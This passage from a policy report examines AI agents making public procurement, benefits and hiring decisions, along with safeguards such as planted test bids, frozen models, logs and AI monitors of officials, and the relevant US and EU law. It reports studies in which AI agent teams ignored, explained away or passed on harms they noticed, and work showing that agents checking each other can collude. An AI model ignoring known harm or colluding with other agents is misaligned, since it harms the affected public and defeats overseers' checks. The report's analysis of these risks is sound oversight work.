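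Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everyone. They also told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. None of this reliably closed the gap. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job, so they tested the whole program less often. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. On the sepsis task, whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84 per cent of the difference. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

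The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. An independent ethics lead had a similar effect on consulting proposals with Claude Opus 4.1, the model that showed the clearest gap on that task.

A tender could suffer from the same problem if one agent checks certificates, another reads the technical proposals and a third reviews their notes, because none of them has the job of checking whether the award as a whole looks rigged. An office should give that job to one agent or, better, one person, with a written list of what to look for. However, a lead agent that can change any finding would be an obvious target for capture. It would be safer to let the lead stop an award but not choose another winner. The agents in these experiments were all cooperative and every team ran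 on a single Claude model, so the results don't show how well two separately run models from different suppliers would check each other. Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that agents that check each other's work can also collude.

### Checking: tests, logs and new suppliers

An auditor can also plant cases whose right answer is known, such as a bid without a required certificate, an excellent bid from an unknown firm, or a file that shows an unpaid benefit. A fake bid in a live tender would mislead the competitors, so the auditor should run it on a closed copy of the tender. Planted cases can expose favouritism and a model that has changed without notice. They stop working when the people who run the agent learn what they look like, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

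Offices can't simply buy such tests. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, sets out six requirements that a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, should meet before a public body relies on it. The tasks should be realistic, depend on one another as the steps of real work do, and come from the public sector or a setting with the same requirements. The results should cover performance, cost and fairness between groups. Of 518 papers on agent benchmarks, 308 used realistic tasks. Of those, 94 linked the tasks into a process, and eight of the 94 concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. Across all 518 papers, 20.7 per cent reported cost and 1.9 per cent reported fairness.

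A language model sorted most of these papers. In a sample, it identified fewer public-sector benchmarks than the researchers did, so there may be more than eight such benchmarks. Its count of fairness measures was close to theirs, and the gap in fairness measures matters most to an office worried about favouritism.

Publishing the agent's logs, with trade secrets and personal data removed, directly restores auditability. A benefits office can't publish its files, but it can give each claimant their own. Many offices don't yet have the logs. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies and found that few had AI-specific rules on logging or oversight. Data protection and security staff could veto a project, but they usually became involved when it started or gained a new feature,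 and oversight largely ended once they approved it. All six officials had taken a course on AI in the public sector, so a typical agency may be further behind.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend keeping some central oversight but also spreading it to the departments that use an agent, because a distant compliance unit can't follow everything the agent does. That makes sense, but the experiments with agent teams suggest that making everybody partly responsible is risky. A department could read the agent's logs every week, with one named person outside the department accountable for making sure this happens.

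Changing suppliers from time to time limits how long a captured or biased model can do harm, which is the reason Tirole gave for rotating inspectors. Each change costs money and requires the office to repeat all its tests. It also gives an official another chance to pick a model that favours a friend's bids, unless someone else chooses. Long contracts can prevent such changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, some of which last a decade or more. Only 5.3 per cent of their provisions dealt with transparency, and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. An office that wants logs, frozen versions and an exit clause has to ask for them before it signs.

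### Using AI to watch the officials

AI can also do the checking while people keep the discretion. Brazil's comptroller general has about 1,157 audit staff and roughly 500 new tenders a day to monitor. *ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes the office's system of the same name, which runs 37 automated tests on the tenders. Some search the documents for phrases that typically restrict competition, others look up suppliers in government databases, and one compares prices with past purchases. Staff switch off tests that perform badly. Auditors decide whether an alert indicates a real problem. An audit that starts from an alert can take as little as eight days, compared with an average of 400 for a conventional audit.

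The OECD's *Robot Alice* reports that ALICE analysed 190,923 purchases in 2023 and that its alerts led to 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases. Between 2019 and 2022, offices suspended or cancelled bids worth more than R$9.7 billion after its alerts. These figures come from the comptroller's office, and a suspended tender may contain an honest mistake. Diálogo Político's *The fight against corruption from a new technological paradigm* adds that such tools adapt slowly to new tricks and that there are too few expert auditors to follow up on their alerts. A study of 31 Brazilian anti-corruption tools, summarised by BIT-ACT (2023), found little concern about bias in the code.

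Brazil's audit court, the TCU, has its own version, and has replaced fixed search patterns with language models in a pilot with eight organisations. *ALICE 360 V2* (2025) describes three agents: one sorts purchases into categories, another compares prices within them, and a third reviews the categories every week. The court likens this to the separation of powers. A person must also approve changes to the categories, and the experiments with agent teams suggest that this safeguard probably matters more than dividing the work among agents. The court reports a success rate of 70 to 75 per cent and thinks that greater precision wouldn't be worth the cost.

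That may be acceptable for a monitor, but not for an evaluator that awards contracts. Suppose 10 of 500 tenders are rigged, and a monitor catches eight of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It raises about 32 alerts, three quarters of them false. An auditor can clear the 24 honest officials in a few days. If the same system had the power to cancel awards, 24 firms would lose contracts they had won fairly.

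China uses AI to detect corruption by both officials and bidders. *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (吕, 2026) describes a case in the city of Jiangshan, where a system re-examined an old street-lighting tender with 26 bidders and flagged the winner for having unusually high marks despite unremarkable credentials. Investigators then found that the firm's owner had paid 500,000 yuan to get help through a local official, Feng Jiang. The official had thought that nobody would discover what two people did in secret. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison in November 2025.

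Hefei's system looks for bidders who work together. In two supposedly independent bids for a sewer pipeline, it found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors. Local officials say its alerts have helped solve 324 collusion cases. South Korea has a similar system, which evaluates about 60,000 procurement cases a year. The Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026) reports that over seven years the South Korean system brought in fines of nearly 40 times its maintenance costs.

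Monitoring can go too far. Wang Conghu, a procurement scholar at Renmin University, says in 凤凰网's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026) that some tendering bodies now hesitate to hold even normal meetings with firms. An official who never talks to builders may write a worse specification. Corrupt officials can also learn to give the favoured firm high marks only when its credentials are good enough to justify the marks. Whoever controls the monitor can make it overlook a friend, although they can't use it to award a contract.

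This approach suits those who agree with Kelman that officials need more freedom, because an office can relax a rule and watch what happens. It does less for the family just above the income ceiling. A monitor can notice that a caseworker treats similar families differently, but if the office uses a table to decide, every similar family gets the same refusal and the monitor finds nothing wrong.

### Too tight, or loosened too quietly

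Enough limits leave an agent little room for judgment. An agent that may move 8.3 points, waive nothing and consider only published criteria will usually pick the lowest bidder, and the office must also pay for audits, test files and a second model. For road salt or printer paper, the office might as well keep the lowest-bid rule. In benefits, the argument for an agent was that it would correct 80 of the table's 100 wrong answers. If it may act only on listed kinds of hardship, and the list covers half of those 80 cases, it will correct only 40.

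Better checks can allow more judgment. With 70 points for price and 30 for quality, the overprice stays within 10 per cent as long as nobody can rig a quality gap of more than 6.4 points, since 70/(70 – 6.4) is 1.1. An office that could show, with replay tests and planted bids, that it reliably catches larger rigged gaps could therefore use judgment for 30 points instead of 8.3. This partly answers Reiss's complaint about the missing optimum, because the amount of discretion an office can allow depends on the size of the abuse it can detect, and an office that can't detect any should keep the 8.3-point cap.

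The opposite danger is that someone loosens the limits a little at a time. For example, going from 20 judged points to 25 would look minor in a settings file, but it raises the possible overprice from 33 to 50 per cent. The same can happen to a list of permitted waivers, or to the share of tenders that a panel decides again.

Discretion is bounded only if the decider can't change the limits. When the decider is an AI agent, the people who run it must not be able to change them either. The cap, the waiver rules and the audit rate therefore belong in a published regulation that another body controls. Loosening these limits isn't always wrong. When Italy raised its ceiling for negotiated contracts in steps, delays got shorter and there was little sign of extra corruption. But Italy did this openly, which allowed researchers to measure the effect.

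The table sets out what each safeguard mainly protects and how an office might apply it.

| Safeguard | Mainly protects | Procurement | Benefits | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entry rules | Against favouritism; auditability | Price and documents decide which bids are valid | Table sets the minimum payment | Exam sets the shortlist |
| Cap on judgment | Against favouritism | About 8.3 points in 100 for a 10% limit | Agent may add up to a fixed sum, never subtract | Choice only among the top marks |
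| Criteria published first | Against favouritism; auditability | In the call for bids | In the benefit rules | In the job advertisement |
| Finding on each criterion | Auditability | With the page of the bid | With the document relied on | With the evidence for each qualification |
| Waivers outside the model | Against favouritism | Named official, published before the award | Named caseworker, reported as totals | Named manager, recorded on file |
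| Frozen model and instructions | Against capture; auditability | From before the deadline until the award | For a fixed period, with dated changes | For each recruitment round |
| Random human re-decision | Against favouritism and capture | Panel ranks a sample of tenders afresh | Caseworker decides refusals as well as payments | Panel ranks a sample of applicants afresh |
| Second model | Against manipulation and capture | From another supplier, run separately | Looks for missed entitlements | Looks for missed qualifications |
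| Planted test cases | Against favouritism and capture | Closed copy of a real tender | Files with known mistakes | Invented CVs of known quality |
| Logs | Auditability | Published after the award | Given to the claimant | Given to the applicant and an auditor |
| Change of supplier | Against capture | Between tenders | At the end of a short contract | Between recruitment rounds |
| AI monitor of officials | Against favouritism; auditability | Odd scores, tailored clauses, high prices | Unequal treatment of similar claims | Unequal treatment of similar applicants |

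## What the law requires when a machine decides

Offices can adopt these safeguards voluntarily, but whether anyone can force them to depends on who lost out and where. Most of the relevant law is older than language models, and its drafters assumed a person would decide.

### The White Sands contract

The US Army chose Southwest Range Services, which was already doing the job, to support weapons tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX International, a losing bidder, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears such complaints. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) puts TRAX's price at $420.0 million and Southwest Range's at $449.4 million. Both firms had the top rating for mission capability, but the official who made the choice found more strengths in Southwest Range's proposal and judged them worth the extra $29.4 million.

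The tender allowed this because the other criteria together counted for significantly more than price. Southwest Range couldn't have won under a lowest-bid rule. But that rule would have suited this contract badly, because the Army reimburses the contractor's costs, which the bids only estimate.

The Army had also marked TRAX down for planning to mirror the range's organisation when it took over the existing staff. TRAX's proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army admitted the mistake. GAO still denied the protest on 14 May 2026, in a decision that doesn't mention AI. The official hadn't mentioned this weakness when explaining why Southwest Range was better, so GAO concluded that the mistake hadn't hurt TRAX's chances.

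In late July, TRAX asked the Court of Federal Claims to order a new evaluation. In its complaint, TRAX blames the mistaken weakness on a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that the Army maintains the official who chose the winner didn't use AI to evaluate proposals. TRAX says the Army refused to tell it whether the evaluation board did, and that the official simply adopted the board's findings. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

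TRAX may be right, but tired people also misread proposals. The case already shows a gap in auditability, because TRAX knows its ratings, its rival's price and the official reasons, but not whether a person or a model wrote those reasons.

An earlier protest didn't settle the matter either. Salient CRGT alleged that a Defense Department agency had used AI instead of people to evaluate bids. Washington Technology reports that GAO treated that allegation as abandoned. GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026) lists the protest as denied on 5 January 2026.

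### Why a protest depends on someone's judgment

As of October 2026, no acquisition rule covers the use of AI in bid evaluation, according to Federal News Network. A losing bidder therefore has to rely on general procurement law. It can ask the agency for a debriefing, protest to GAO or go to court, but neither GAO nor the court will score the bids again.

The court asks whether the award was arbitrary. The agency has to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a test from a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. Tillipman explains in *Abdicated Judgment* that the acquisition regulation also requires the decision to represent the "independent judgment" of the source selection authority, the official who picks the winner. That official has to document the reasons for any tradeoffs. The official may use other people's reports, but courts have objected when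 officials merely "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses listed in them.

Courts defer to agencies because weighing bids is the agency's job. TRAX argues that if an official merely signed what a model wrote, it is hard to see what judgment the court would be deferring to. This argument seems strong if TRAX's allegations are true.

Tillipman accepts that officials have always relied on evaluation boards without reconstructing their reasoning, but points out that an official can question a board member or send the work back. A commercial model's licence may prevent the agency from examining how the model weighed a bid. The agency can ask the model for its reasons, but these may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. She recommends that agencies use only tools that give readable reasons, follow the published criteria, link each conclusion to the proposal and let evaluators reject the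 output.

Courts enforce the duty to explain. Ward & Berry's *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (2026) describes a January 2026 case in which the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because nothing in the evaluation connected the ratings to the proposals. The Army had to explain that connection even though it had used a streamlined procedure.

A language model could have written the missing explanation in seconds. Tillipman warns that AI can make a record both longer and less meaningful. A court can easily see when reasons are missing, but it may not notice when well-written reasons had nothing to do with the choice.

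The wording of the regulation may also change. Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026) makes the contracting officer the source selection authority unless the head of the agency appoints "another individual", which presumably means a person. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that in June the government published the first four of twelve proposed rules that will revise the whole regulation. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, has already approved a departure from the old text on negotiated contracts. The ban on arbitrary awards is in a statute, so rewriting the regulation would not remove it.

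GSA has also proposed a clause on AI. Password Protected's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) describes it as covering data rights, disclosure, security and performance when agencies buy AI. The clause doesn't tell agencies how to use AI when choosing between bidders, although better disclosure by suppliers could help an agency defend an award. In July, contracting experts and AI companies still found the revised draft too vague, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026).

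### Losing a benefit

Americans who lose a benefit have a constitutional claim, which losing bidders don't need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The state had to tell recipients its reasons, let them question hostile witnesses, and provide an impartial decision-maker who would explain the decision and identify the evidence behind it. Nobody can cross-examine a language model in quite that way, though a replay test may be the nearest equivalent.

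The Court gave less protection to recipients of disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against what those safeguards would cost the government, and decided that the government could stop payments before holding a hearing. An AI agent could change the result of that test. A second evaluation by a different model might cost a few cents, so an office would struggle to argue that it couldn't afford one.

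Both cases were about people already receiving benefits. The Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants have the same protection, though many lower courts think they do. The question matters because offices seldom discover wrongful refusals on their own.

In 2016 a federal court held in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the formula Idaho used to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities produced arbitrary results and violated due process. When some budgets fell sharply, the notices didn't adequately explain why, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret. Once the formula came out, the claimants' lawyers could show that the state had built it on unreliable data, much of which it had thrown out.

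That victory depended on the lawyers having a formula to examine. If Idaho had asked a language model to set each budget, they would have had to test the model on sample cases instead, and a court would have had to give them access to the same model.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added rules for federal agencies in April 2025. Its memorandum M-25-21 classes AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The uses presumed to be high-impact include decisions about access to federal benefits. The memorandum gave agencies a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training the staff who oversee them and offering people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

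A claimant generally can't sue to enforce an OMB memorandum, and this one binds only federal agencies. States run Medicaid and unemployment insurance, so the memorandum doesn't cover Nevada's plan to have a model draft unemployment appeal rulings. Even federal agencies may not apply the high-impact label consistently. David Timm, a procurement lawyer quoted by Washington Technology, complains that few civilian agencies apply that label to AI that evaluates bids. He thinks they have either skipped the minimum safeguards or failed to disclose them.

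### Europe's limits on automated decisions

German law is close to what Citron proposed for decisions that call for a standard. A German authority may fully automate an administrative decision only if a law authorises this and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment (Covilla, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*).

His example is a health inspector who finds bad fruit in a shop. The inspector must judge whether the fruit counts as rotten, then choose whether to close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the problem in the local newspaper. The choice of penalty is clearly discretionary, so software couldn't make it alone in Germany. It is less clear whether software could decide that the fruit was rotten, because German law allows leeway in judging such conditions only in specific cases. Spanish law doesn't explicitly ban automating either step.

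The German limit applies only to decisions made wholly by machine. If an official signs whatever the software recommends, the office can say that a person decided. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar weakness, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions if the decisions affect them significantly. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all with safeguards.

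In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made this limit harder to avoid. A bank had refused someone a loan after a German credit agency gave them a poor score. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office or employer might not escape Article 22 by having someone approve an AI evaluator's score, particularly if that person almost never disagrees with it. But the case involved two separate companies, and courts may treat advice produced inside one office differently.

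In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had actually been used. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the supplier of the assessment claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

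That is close to a right to a replay test. A refused claimant could ask whether the decision would have been different with one more payslip, and an office that had kept its model could find out. The answer would also be easier to check than a paragraph of reasons. But the GDPR protects only individuals, so a construction company that loses a tender can't use it.

### The AI Act's list

The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The list includes AI used to recruit or select workers, and AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Procurement isn't on the list. Covilla notes that the Act neither prohibits automated discretion nor regulates it as such.

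Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, test for accuracy and build in automatic logging. An employer or benefits office that uses such a system will have to tell applicants about it, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. Public bodies will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they use it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. Since this right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

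Logs kept for six months would help someone who appeals promptly, but they would be little help to someone who receives a Robodebt-style demand five years later, or to an auditor looking for a pattern over several budget cycles.

Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, losing bidders can ask why they lost and what advantages the winning bid had. The criteria for awarding a contract must not give the office "unrestricted freedom of choice". Telling an AI agent only to choose the best value would probably break that rule, as would giving an official the same instruction.

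### A rejected job application

Rejected job applicants in the United States usually have the least basis for challenging a decision. A private employer generally doesn't have to explain why it chose someone else, whether or not it used AI. Applicants' main federal protection is the law against discrimination.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. A federal judge ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because it had allegedly taken over their job of rejecting candidates. She rejected the idea that discrimination law should treat software differently from a person doing the same work. In May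 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

*Mobley v. Workday* matters because one supplier's software can screen people for thousands of employers. If the supplier can be liable, it has a stronger reason to test for bias than any single customer could give it. The case may also reveal how the software works, which an applicant is unlikely to find out alone.

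State and city laws add different duties. Since 2023, New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, along with notice to candidates. California has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decisions for four years. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in hiring since January 2026 and requires employers to tell people when they use it. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but legislators postponed its start. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so employers can't be sure how long those laws will last.

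All these laws mainly address discrimination against groups. If a private employer tells its AI agent to prefer the director's nephew, a rejected applicant has no claim under them unless the preference also discriminates on a ground such as race, sex or age. Civil service law is stricter about public jobs. Its requirement to hire on merit and its limits on employing relatives go back to the Pendleton Act.

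### What the law leaves to each office

An AI agent makes many choices before anyone sees a result. It might search one company register and not another, or decide that a certificate needs no follow-up. A court that reviews only the final signed decision may never learn about either choice. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), by a working group of officials from several governments, points out that a person may set the goal and the boundaries without directing each step. The officials think capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

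The law comes closer to securing auditability than the other two protections that rigid rules provide. American bidders and benefit recipients can get reasons that a court will review, and so can many people in Europe. But they can't always get the agent's instructions or logs, or even an admission that an office used an agent. Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, thinks the TRAX case could force the government to hand over such material if the case survives a motion to dismiss. A ruling that the prompts and outputs belong in the record would probably help losing bidders more than another general duty to give reasons.

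The law also forbids much favouritism, but it is hard to prove. To establish unequal treatment, TRAX had to show that a feature of its proposal was nearly identical to one the Army had praised in its rival's. It failed because its organisation chart had an extra layer of management. A replay test could supply evidence of unequal treatment, but American procurement law gives a losing bidder no established right to ask for one.

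The law leaves protection against capture almost entirely to each office. Bribery is a crime whether an official changes a score or a prompt. But no general rule requires an office to publish its agent's instructions after an award, freeze them during a tender, or prevent the same person from both choosing the model and overruling it. The AI Act's security duty covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to manipulate a high-risk system, which includes a dishonest applicant but not a manager who is authorised to edit the prompt.

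Covilla would make the duties to take care and give reasons, and how strictly courts review a decision, depend on how the decision affects the individuals concerned. That works well for benefits but less well for procurement, because a road salt contract that goes to the minister's friend may cost each taxpayer only a few cents. The public still needs protection against such losses, and few people will have enough at stake to sue.
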